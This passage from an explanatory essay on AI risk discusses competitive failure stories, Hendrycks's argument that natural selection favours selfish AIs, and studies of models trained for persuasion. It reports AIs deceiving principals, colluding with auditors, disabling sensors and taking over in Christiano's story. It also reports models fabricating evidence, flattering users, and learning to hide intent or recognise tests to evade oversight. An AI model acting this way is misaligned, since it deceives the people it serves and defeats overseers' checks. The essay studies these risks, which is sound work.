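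Critch asked Shulman to put a percentage on his confidence and offered his own odds. Critch saw at least a 10 per cent chance that during this century two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity unintentionally went extinct. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. Both estimates were well below those he would have given three years earlier, because AI researchers had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate AI.

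Shulman gave no percentage in his reply. He thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though they probably wouldn't. He expected reasonably effective alignment to remove a large majority of the danger, because he saw competition as dangerous mainly when it leads people to give poorly aligned AIs too much freedom.

Critch's 10 per cent contradicts this less directly than it seems to, because it covers every race to the bottom, not just those in which the AIs are aligned. Christiano told AXRP in December 2021 that failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation. That is an expected loss of value, while Critch's figure is a probability of extinction, so the two can't be compared directly.

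### A war begun in good faith

Another commenter tried to construct a disaster scenario with no treacherous AI and no leader who knowingly gambles with human survival. Two governments hand most military decisions to AIs, wrongly believing the AIs are extremely good at them. The AIs commit themselves to retaliate almost instantly against certain threats. They tell their governments about these commitments and sincerely recommend them as the safest policy. Then something triggers the commitments and war begins. Nobody steps in, either because the war moves too fast or because the leaders believe their AIs still have the best chance of winning it. The fighting goes on until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery.

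These AIs are incompetent but still intent-aligned, so the story is a real exception to the claim that aligned AIs would prevent catastrophe.

Shulman found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI capable enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast the risk of using them. Bargaining could still fail, but the result shouldn't be a surprise.

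The commenter replied that leaders might see an AI do well in many other fields and assume it would do well in this one too. Competition could make them deploy it before testing that assumption, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Leaders would also find it hard to take back control during a war, since even a short pause could put them at a disadvantage.

Accurate forecasts might not be enough either. Suppose an honest adviser says that a retaliation policy carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophic war each year, and leaders accept this because they consider disarmament riskier. Over fifty years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, even though no single year's decision looks insane.

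Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, considers human control over warfare essential. He told Luisa Rodriguez that "we don't have good answers" for how to end a war fought at superhuman speed. In 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The rules required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to report an attack, but he judged it a false alarm. The people in Critch's war story, by contrast, follow their instructions. Petrov's case suggests that a human check can help if the person doing it is willing to depart from the rules and has a few minutes to think.

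### Christiano's rival story

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which describes a similar economy but gives a different explanation of what goes wrong. In the story, AI systems run factories, design weapons and invest money. People soon can't judge whether a factory design is good, so they train the AIs on results. Investors reward a financial adviser when their balance goes up, and an army rewards its drones when a city seems safe.

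At first the failures are easy to see. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while making all communications from it look normal. People respond by penalising frauds discovered later, auditing the auditors and adding cameras. Each fix works, and the AIs learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as bad.

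As the world grows more complicated, people set up watchdog AIs to warn them of trouble, but they can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Auditing AIs trained to be reassuring find no problem, while more sceptical ones always find a problem but can't explain it in terms people understand. In the end, AIs disable the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news, so everything looks fine in the records even though humans are dead or powerless.

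In this story, the United States could shut down the automated economy early on, but it would fall behind China militarily unless China did the same. People adopt safety rules only if the rules don't significantly reduce competitiveness. Rival AIs keep competing with one another, so the outcome doesn't depend on all of them conspiring.

Christiano nevertheless says every machine in the story is misaligned, because each is trying to make things look good to people in hindsight rather than to give them what they really want. An aligned watchdog would explain how the sensors were likely to fail and advise people how to prevent it. He believed intent alignment would be enough to avoid the Production Web, but that AI posed other existential risks it wouldn't solve.

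Someone living through either story would see rising wealth, incomprehensible factories and satisfied customers until late in the process. The difference would be in what the AIs know and whether they share it. Christiano's diagnosis is right if an AI can foresee the disaster and keeps quiet, while Critch's fits better if the AI gives a clear warning and people carry on because of their rivals.

Christiano didn't present the story as his main prediction. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expected. The story also leaves out the effects of using powerful AIs to work on alignment, which he thought people would do on a large scale. It takes place over about three years, and he thought people would have a better chance of solving the problem with more time.

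In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he returned to the problem of understanding. Many fast AIs with deep expertise could make the world hard for people to follow. People who deploy an AI now often have to understand the work it will do, but they may eventually automate that too. A board with an honest AI might then have no independent way to tell that it was honest.

### How costly check-ins are, and whether advice makes agreement easier

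One commenter traced much of the disagreement to how much effort the check-ins take. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, an AI that needed them would be only slightly misaligned, and it would make sense to say that competition removed the safeguard. If each one took a large fraction of the effort of training the AI, the AI would have been badly misaligned to begin with. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as AIs become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but still become too slow for a competitive company.

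Developers could measure this by letting an AI run part of a business for a month, having a team bring it back into line with what the owners want, and recording how many hours that took. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether check-ins are getting harder. It would also show whether an AI left alone corrects its own errors, which would help settle the argument about compounding.

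The other disagreement is over whether good advice would help rivals agree. Christiano accepted that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining. Critch feared that companies would settle for AIs reliable enough to strengthen their own position, without asking whether those AIs could join an agreement that protects everyone. Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories in his alignment newsletter, thought that solving either the alignment or the coordination problem would make the stories much less plausible. Critch agreed, and asked for more people to work on coordination because so few did.

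Better advice could make agreements easier by showing leaders what they stand to lose and how to verify promises. It could also make them harder if each side's AI finds cleverer ways to cheat or tells its principal that victory is within reach. In the AI race experiment, language models adopted more extreme policies than people did, so AI advisers may not favour restraint. Researchers could run the same game with human players who each have an AI adviser, and vary whether the advisers can verify what the other side has done. If players with advisers reached and kept more agreements even when cheating was hard to detect, Kosoy and Shulman would have much better grounds for their optimism.

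## The natural selection argument

An aligned AI can warn its company about the dangers of competition only if the company keeps using it. Suppose some furniture makers find the warnings tiresome and switch to a purchasing AI that hesitates less. Like the AI that skipped checks on where timber came from, this one could replace more careful AIs without anyone retraining an AI to be less careful. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that changes like this could leave people dependent on a more intelligent species for their survival, as gorillas now depend on humans.

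His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that people would otherwise use to decide which AIs spread.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish.

The first premise is only that selection *may* dominate. To make the conclusion probable, the premise would have to be nearly as strong as Hendrycks's claim, in lecture slides with the same title as the paper, that selection *will* dominate.

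### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour selfish if it helps the AI's own information spread at others' expense, whatever the AI is trying to do. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, likewise has no intentions when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. By Hendrycks's definition, an AI is selfish if it takes over a clerk's job or becomes so entangled in a power grid that nobody dares switch it off. An AI that sacrificed itself for its own copies would also be selfish, because the copies carry the same information.

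An intent-aligned AI could do any of these things on its owner's orders, so the argument applies to a world of obedient AIs. But Hendrycks's broad definition also makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds, because it covers both AIs that replace clerks and AIs that lie to their employers. AIs that replace clerks will almost certainly spread because employers want them, but that isn't evidence that AIs that lie to their employers will spread too.

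### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, none of which refers to genes: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same. Hendrycks uses a version close to Lewontin's 1985 restatement, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, and argues that AIs meet every condition.

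| Condition | Meaning | How AIs meet it, according to Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|
| **Variation** | Individuals have different traits | Many developers and users adapt AIs to different tasks, with different goals and constraints |
| **Retention** | Later versions resemble earlier ones | Developers modify old models, imitate rivals and reuse designs and data |
| **Differential fitness** | Some variants spread faster than others | People copy AIs that are more accurate or cheaper, and keep those that are hard to remove |

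Natural selection requires variation among AIs, which could be missing if one developer supplied everyone. Hendrycks imagines a trustworthy company that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to compete. He thinks this is highly improbable, partly because an army and an advertising agency want different things from an AI.

Retention is the least obvious condition, because an AI doesn't have offspring, but selection needs only some resemblance between one version and the next. Modern chemistry descends from alchemy, for example, because each generation of scholars kept some of what the last one taught. Designs can also spread between rival products, as when Microsoft built Edge, its replacement for Internet Explorer, on the technology behind Google's Chrome. Similarly, a developer that trains a new model from scratch retains something from earlier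 models if it reuses the data and methods that worked last time.

In an appendix, Hendrycks gives stricter conditions, following Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). The trait must help cause the difference in fitness, not just accompany it. Descendants must also keep the variation without "developmental bias", a tendency for each new generation to shift in a particular direction whatever its parents were like. Developers could introduce such a bias by training every new model to be cautious, however reckless its predecessor was. Reckless AIs could then sell best for years without the population becoming more reckless.

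The basic conditions for natural selection are very easy to meet. Hendrycks lists musical genres and car designs among the things that satisfy them, and neither threatens to replace humanity. He says AI is different because it can act by itself and, unlike a political party, could carry on without people. He also accepts that meeting the conditions does not settle how intense selection will be, but he expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, vary widely and compete hard.

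### Selection against correction

The Price equation, named after George Price, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the amount of the trait that an AI has, *z̄* is the population's average, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average over one generation. An AI's fitness, *w*, is the number of descendants it leaves, and *w̄* is the average fitness. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if AIs with more of the trait leave more descendants and negative if they leave fewer. Δ*z* is the difference between an AI's trait and the average among its descendants, and E is the average over the present population.

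The descendants' average trait is E[*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)]/*w̄*, because an AI with twice as many descendants counts twice as much. Subtracting *z̄* and separating the *z* and Δ*z* terms gives the equation. The first term measures selection, and the second measures everything that changes the trait between an AI and its successors, including deliberate correction by developers.

Suppose half of all purchasing AIs follow a strict rule never to break the law (*z* = 1), and each leaves one descendant (*w* = 1.0). The other half follow a looser rule (*z* = 0) and leave 1.1 descendants on average. The average fitness is 1.05, and the covariance of *w* and *z* is 0.5 − 1.05 × 0.5 = −0.025. If every descendant keeps its parent's rule, the second term is zero, and the strict share changes by −0.025/1.05, or −2.4 percentage points, falling from 50 to 47.6 per cent in one generation. After twenty generations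 it is about 13 per cent.

Now suppose developers find some of the loose type's descendants in each generation and make them strict. Converting 4.5 per cent of them adds 2.4 percentage points to the strict share, which keeps it at 50 per cent. If developers convert more than 9.1 per cent, the loose type grows more slowly than the strict one and eventually dies out, even though customers still prefer it. The larger the loose type's advantage, the more of its descendants developers have to convert.

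| Loose type's advantage in fitness | Conversion that keeps an even split | Conversion above which the loose type dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% |

Even if selection favours an undesirable trait, the trait may not become dominant. The outcome depends on whether correction is stronger than selection, and Hendrycks doesn't estimate the strength of either.

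Faster change could make the loose type harder to eliminate. Hendrycks thinks AIs that modify themselves might eventually change hundreds or thousands of times an hour. If developers can inspect the population only once every ten generations, the loose type grows 2.6 times as much as the strict type between inspections, and developers have to convert more than 61 per cent of it each time to eliminate it. At present, developers usually take months to replace a major model, so they have time to test the new one first. They lose that time if they let AIs revise one another without approval. Even with enough time, they can convert only the loose AIs they recognise.

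### Why "don't get caught" can beat "never break the law"

In Hendrycks's story, responsible companies tell their AIs never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught breaking it. The second instruction leaves an AI with more options. Suppose a furniture maker can save $100,000 by buying illegally cut timber, but would be fined $500,000 if caught. If the chance of detection is *q*, the expected gain is $100,000 − $500,000*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 20 per cent. At 5 per cent, it is $75,000.

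The strict AI turns down every such deal, while the loose AI accepts only those with good odds and, if it judges the odds well, makes more money on average. The loose AI might break the law twice a year and otherwise behave like the strict one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that its advantage depends on weak detection or small fines.

Better detection may not reverse the result, though. If the chance of getting caught rises to 30 per cent, the loose AI stops buying illegal timber and earns the same as the strict AI. Its share of the population stops growing but doesn't fall, and the loose AI will break the law again once the chance of getting caught drops. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when punishment is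 likely.

Strict AIs can become more common only if loose AIs are at a disadvantage even when they behave well. Customers might pay more for an AI if an auditor has confirmed that it is strict, or regulators might punish a company for giving the loose instruction at all. Loose AIs that overestimate their chances of going undetected would also lose out to strict ones.

A penalty for the whole lineage would be harder to avoid. Suppose 10,000 copies of one model each break the law once a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection. Each company takes a small risk, but the chance that at least one copy is caught in a given year is 99.995 per cent. If a single discovery led every customer to abandon the model, its developer would have good reason to make it strict about obeying the law. This works only if customers can abandon the model, and Hendrycks expects that being difficult to remove will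 help AIs spread.

The AI that buys illegal timber in this example harms the forest's owner while doing what its company asked. To reach the more alarming conclusion that AIs will deceive their own principals, Hendrycks has to show that such deception also helps AIs spread.

### Whether evolution could also make AIs kind

Natural selection has produced plenty of cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry neighbours, and worker ants spend their lives feeding their colony and have no offspring. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms thought to explain such behaviour and argues that they would make AIs kind to each other but not to people.

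**Kin selection** favours helping relatives. A gene for helping relatives will spread if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the gene spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks reverses the inequality, requiring *c*/*b* to be greater than *r*, but this error doesn't undermine his argument. He thinks AIs and people are too different for *r* to be much above zero, while two copies of one model would be like identical twins. Kin selection would then encourage AIs to favour one another.

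Hendrycks is probably right that kinship won't protect us. An animal that helps a sibling helps to spread the gene that made it helpful. People don't carry an AI's disposition to help them, so saving a person doesn't spread it in that way. A language model has absorbed an enormous amount of human writing, which might make it our relative if information is what counts, but that general resemblance isn't enough.

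**Reciprocity** is more promising. An AI might help people because they return the favour, or because it wants a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks this will last only while people have something to offer. If an AI thinks a million times faster than a person, waiting one second for an answer is like waiting 11 days. He expects it to have as little reason to cooperate with people as people have to cooperate with ravens.

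The argument about reciprocity is the weakest part of Hendrycks's case. People don't have to think as fast as AIs to control something AIs need. As long as people own the data centres and can cut off the electricity, AIs that treat them well have a better chance of being copied. In Lo and Zhao's model, people likewise have leverage while AIs need their help to recover from failures. Reciprocity fails in the way Hendrycks describes only after people have lost control of what AIs need, so its failure can't explain how they lose that control. Something else has to explain that loss, such as competition to remove human checks or the growth of automated firms that trade mostly with each other.

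**Group selection** occurs when groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. Darwin thought a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most others. Hendrycks replies that once humans contribute nothing to a group of AIs, the group would do better without them. He also notes that competition between groups can make groups more vicious to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but attack other troops without mercy.

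But for now, the competing groups are mostly companies that contain both people and AIs. If an AI secretly steals from the furniture maker, the company is more likely to fail, and the AI loses a customer. Competition between companies should therefore favour AIs that are loyal to their own company, at least where disloyalty costs it money. It protects the sawmill much less, and it does little for directors whose AI makes its reports look better than they should, if the company's profits don't suffer. Hendrycks's comparison with chimpanzees fits this situation, since the AIs would be loyal to their own company but ruthless towards outsiders.

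**Moral reasoning** might lead AIs to treat people well even if doing so didn't help the AIs spread. Hendrycks objects that this requires that there are moral truths an AI can discover, that these truths are good for people, and that the AI chooses to follow them. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all three would hold only about half the time. A utilitarian AI, which wants as much total happiness as possible, might replace people with digital minds that use less energy. A Kantian AI might refuse to kill or deceive people without caring whether their lives went well.

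These are good reasons not to wait for AIs to discover morality by themselves, but developers can still teach it to them. Developers can train an AI to behave decently without settling whether moral claims are objectively true, though that behavior then has to persist under competition.

### Cowen's complaint that there is no model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he did not understand why Hendrycks found his own argument so forceful. He complained that the paper has no model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many, and asked what kind of model could justify Hendrycks's public estimate that the probability of doom is above 80 per cent.

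Cowen wanted a model to include two simple facts. First, people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on. Some may want a ruthless AI, but most employers don't look for that in an assistant. Second, people can offer AIs contracts that reward good results, as they do with human employees. In economic theory, such a contract can get the best possible outcome from an agent that doesn't mind risk. A more cautious agent will shirk somewhat, and if AIs shirked completely, people would stop investing in them.

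His complaint is fair, because Hendrycks mentions the Price equation several times without estimating any of its terms, and loose AIs with a 10 per cent advantage can either take over or go extinct. Cowen's first point also suggests that the covariance between fitness and helpfulness will often be positive.

However, users can only reward what they see. Hendrycks lists both real usefulness and the appearance of usefulness among the traits that help an AI spread. Suppose one AI does work worth 8 points and reports it accurately, while another does work worth 7 and makes it look like 9. Customers who rely on the reports will choose the second. Contracts have the same weakness, because they reward measured results. An AI that pleases its user may still harm other people, who have no say in whether it gets copied.

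In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AIs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each successor gets. Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with itself. Harris therefore replaces the usual model, in which a species can mutate back and forth between forms, with a branching tree in which no program ever returns to an earlier design.

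Without further assumptions, fitness in this model doesn't have to rise. An AI can be excellent at its job but poor at designing successors, and long-run success depends on how fast its whole lineage grows. For example, a lineage that alternately multiplies by 4 and by 1 doubles per generation on average, so it eventually overtakes one that always multiplies by 1.9. A version that doesn't multiply in its own generation may therefore be a necessary step in the more successful lineage.

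Harris then adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least a minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy that keeps copying itself unchanged. Under these assumptions, good designs can no longer disappear, and almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness it can reach. Selection is then very effective at producing whatever people reward, so if they reward a combination of real capability and successful deception, they get AIs that are good at both.

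Even when average fitness approaches its maximum, the result may not be safe, because a small and shrinking fraction of badly misaligned AIs may still be too many if just one could cause a catastrophe. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs and doesn't let them adapt their designs to how people behave.

The model is a partial answer to Cowen, but it assumes that people keep control of computing power throughout, and Hendrycks doubts that such control means much. He argues that people choose AIs to stay competitive, so natural selection acts through them even when they seem to be breeding AIs deliberately. Hendrycks and colleagues call human influence over selection "nominal" and give OpenAI as an example. It started as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 because it needed money to keep up with richer rivals. The example shows that competition can change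 a developer's aims, but not that it favours AIs that deceive their users. Critics instead compare AI development to domestication, an alternative discussed in *The Selfish Machine*. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the dispute has since drawn in prominent evolutionary biologists.

### Hendrycks's remedies and their limits

Harris suggests allocating computing power according to performance on well-defined tasks, so that AIs gain nothing by charming a human judge. But an objective task can still reward the wrong thing. Hendrycks describes an AI that developers trained, without a human judge, to get a high score in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle the same three targets, crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire, because this scored more than finishing the race.

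Hendrycks's first remedy is nevertheless to give AIs better objectives. He suggests a "moral parliament", which simulates a debate among several moral theories. If people think utilitarianism has a 40 per cent chance of being right, it gets 40 per cent of the delegates. Utilitarian delegates who want to replace humanity might then bargain with Kantian delegates who object to killing, and agree to keep people alive and make them happy. Such bargaining makes an AI less likely to take one theory to an extreme.

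He admits that objectives can't remove every form of deception. Volkswagen sold cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests, and a capable AI might also learn to recognise when somebody is testing it. An AI might also pass its tests without deceit and become selfish after it has gained power and found that selfish behaviour works.

**Internal constraints** are meant to work when nobody is watching. If an AI always reported what it believed, people could ask about its plans. Hendrycks also proposes an artificial conscience, a separate component that checks each action an AI is considering and blocks immoral ones. Other AIs could inspect the AI's internal workings for signs of a dangerous plan.

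Selection could weaken these measures too. An AI might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan is safe, and it would then pass a test for lying. People also deceive themselves. In one survey that Hendrycks cites, 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. He also concedes that neural networks may be too complicated for people to understand how they work inside.

Because every measure is imperfect, Hendrycks recommends using many at once. Three independent tests that each miss 20 per cent of dangerous AIs would together miss only 0.8 per cent. But people then copy the AIs that pass. If one AI in a thousand can get past every test, and this type spreads 10 per cent faster than the rest each generation, it makes up half the population after about 73 generations. Developers therefore have to keep changing the tests, and a low failure rate at first doesn't guarantee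 safety later.

Even AIs with good objectives could produce a bad result together, a problem Hendrycks calls **goal subordination**. In 2010, one part of the US government campaigned to persuade Americans to eat more cheese while another, pursuing its own assignment, urged them to eat less saturated fat. Similarly, if an AI delegates parts of a task to other AIs, those parts may not add up to the original goal. Agents that all want the same thing can also fail to get it. For example, fishermen who want fish to remain in the sea may keep fishing because stopping alone would achieve nothing.

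Hendrycks therefore proposes an institution he calls the **AI Leviathan**, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective powerful enough to keep order among its members. Early humans often banded together to stop a would-be tyrant, and many AIs with different goals might similarly restrain one that was seeking power. Hendrycks thinks this may be the best defence against an AI that is already malicious.

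The Leviathan fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined. Worse, AIs that can cooperate against a rogue AI can also cooperate against people. Hendrycks suggests making the AIs depend on people, for instance by designing them so that they can't function properly unless people are doing well. But he expects AIs without this dependence to have an advantage, so selection would keep favoring them, and the arrangement might at best delay the problem.

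Regulation could act on the competition itself. Hendrycks wants something like the US system for approving new aircraft, and notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in twenty years. Aviation regulators learned many lessons from crashes, but he thinks AI rules must come before the first disaster. He also advises against granting AIs legal rights for the next several decades, because people would then be less free to decide which AIs to copy or shut down.

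National rules would have a limited effect on a worldwide population of AIs. Suppose regulation removes the loose type's advantage everywhere except in a few countries, whose loose AIs make up a tenth of all AIs worldwide. If those AIs grow 10 per cent faster per generation than the rest, they will make up half of the total after 23 generations. Governments could slow this by refusing to buy from companies that use such AIs. Hendrycks goes further and asks companies and countries to cooperate on a scale never seen before to "extinguish competitive pressures".

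## How models change when they are selected for winning

Hendrycks argued that deceptive AIs would spread, but he didn't measure whether deception helps an AI win. Researchers have since begun to test this by rewarding language models for success and then checking how they behave. Bad behavior in these tests could come from training on a flawed score, from a market selecting among variants, or from a lasting goal that a model would keep pursuing in new situations. Evidence for one of these causes isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

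### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played the audience as 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions of a message and picked one.

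El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to write more like the version that most characters preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict each character's thoughts about the two versions, which can reveal why a pitch worked. Text feedback produced somewhat more persuasive models on average.

GPT-4o then checked 1,024 messages from each model for misconduct. In sales, it looked for unfair or deceptive practices. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. The check for "disinformation" was narrower, because GPT-4o only looked for numbers that were not in the source. It flagged a post saying that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article's figure was at least 78. This check would miss false claims without numbers and flag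 correct figures that came from outside the source.

The best-known results pair a gain in success with a larger percentage increase in misconduct:

| Reported result | Where the gain comes from | Where the misconduct figure comes from | Misconduct before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales up 6.3%, deceptive marketing up 14.0% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% → 2.60% |
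| Vote share up 4.9%, disinformation up 22.3% | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Engagement up 7.5%, disinformation up 188.6% | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% → 4.79% |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "sales up 6.3%" means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of contests against its untrained version. The misconduct figures are relative increases, which makes them look much larger than the gains. Only the social media result pairs two figures from the same trained model, but pairing the others that way doesn't reverse them. The Llama model that gained 4.9 points in elections also produced 26.2 per cent more disinformation.

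The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing was from about 23 to about 27 pitches in 1,024, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rise in disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

These counts also limit how much of the models' success the misconduct can explain. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, those pitches would explain only about a third of a percentage point of the gain in sales. On social media, the extra disinformation could explain at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or exaggeration that the checks missed. The experiment therefore shows that dishonesty increased alongside success, but not that it was the main cause.

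### Where the effect was missing

El and Zou counted increases in misconduct in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent under text feedback while engagement rose by 2.4 points. Qwen's sales results were also unusual, because rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent but improved the win rate by less than a tenth of a point.

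El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more persuasive. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19 and 18 per cent respectively. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6 per cent, so what a model learns evidently depends on the audience.

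In a test with real people and 49 products, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to the simulated result. At the measured rate of misrepresentation, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been deceptive, so the test is weak evidence on whether people fall for deception. DeepLearning.AI's *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* describes the small simulated audience as a significant limitation. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

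Every model in the experiment had instructions to be truthful. The sales prompt, for instance, asked for a pitch that stayed "true to the provided description". These instructions did not prevent the increases in misconduct, but El and Zou had no comparison group without them, so nobody can tell from this study how much misconduct they prevented. The audience's choices also gave the model no direct reward for following the instructions.

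### A prosecutor that invents evidence

In a later study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did compare training with and without such guidance. They had Qwen models prosecute historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction.

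When the juror initially put the chance of conviction at 10 per cent, training the smaller of the two main models raised the juror's average final estimate from 59 to 96 per cent. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The effect was much larger than El and Zou found, and here fabrication was associated with success. After adjusting for the difficulty of each case, Wei and colleagues found that false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change their mind were among the tactics most strongly linked to conviction. So were some honest tactics, including logical argument, but the reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest.

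Guidance defining acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced misconduct by 6 per cent in one model and 14 per cent in the other before training began, but the benefit faded as training continued. The models sometimes correctly identified a tactic as prohibited in their written reasoning and then used it anyway. An instruction is evidently a weak safeguard if training keeps rewarding the model for ignoring it.

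Only some of the fabrication was deceit. Later versions of a model were worse at recognising false claims, even though the claims invented late in training were easier to spot. Wei and colleagues then trained models to detect fabrications. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but their overall misconduct hardly changed. A furniture maker whose AI misleads it might therefore need to improve the AI's ability to recognise false claims and also change what the AI is rewarded for.

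The trained models also fabricated more when they played a seller persuading someone to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient, though they had not been trained for either role. They had therefore learned more than how to win over one juror. But both new tasks still called for persuasion, and the models' difficulty in recognising their own fabrications looks more like a bad habit than a plan. To find evidence of a lasting goal, researchers would have to give the models tasks where persuasion was no longer useful and see whether they still tried to persuade people.

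### Whether penalties remove misconduct or hide it

Wei and colleagues also subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each prohibited tactic. Since a completely successful prosecution earned at most about 0.9, a tactic had to move the juror by 30 percentage points to be worth using. This penalty reduced misconduct by more than half, but it also limited how much more persuasive the models became. Their effect on the juror grew by only 26 to 27 per cent, compared with at least 75 per cent without the penalty.

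This is a small-scale example of an alignment tax, since a company that imposed the penalty would sell a less persuasive product than a rival that didn't. The tax fell when the model first learned from honest examples written by a stronger model, so better methods might reduce it further. However, deceptive tactics were harder to eliminate than coercive ones. The model that played the juror also determined which tactics counted as misconduct, so a prosecutor that learned to mislead the juror subtly might have escaped the penalty too.

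Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when developers penalise the visible signs of misconduct, a model can learn to conceal its intentions and continue to misbehave. A falling rate of detected misconduct is therefore good news only if developers can check it independently. For a company, the worst outcome would be a penalty that reduces the model's performance and also makes it harder to supervise.

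### Flattery in ChatGPT

Something similar to El and Zou's experiment happened in a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubtful ideas. OpenAI later said that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and that this had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. Early tests with users had gone well, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

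This resulted from training on a flawed score, since people can approve of answers that are bad for them. It wasn't evidence that flattering models take over a market. OpenAI removed the model after public complaints, before market selection could take effect. But the April update's flattery was crude and easy to notice. If users had liked a milder version and nobody had complained, OpenAI would have had much less reason to withdraw it.

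### A market that made agents worse at arithmetic

In these cases, developers changed the model itself, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, kept the model fixed and tested selection among its copies. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered multiplication problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. When an agent went bankrupt, another copy of Claude wrote its replacement's prompt by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

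Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, an agent lost 500 units for each mistake, so it had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but an agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. A control group had no payments, and the researchers replaced two of its agents at random each round.

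| | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Fines for mistakes** | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| **Charges for tokens** | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| **No selection** | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

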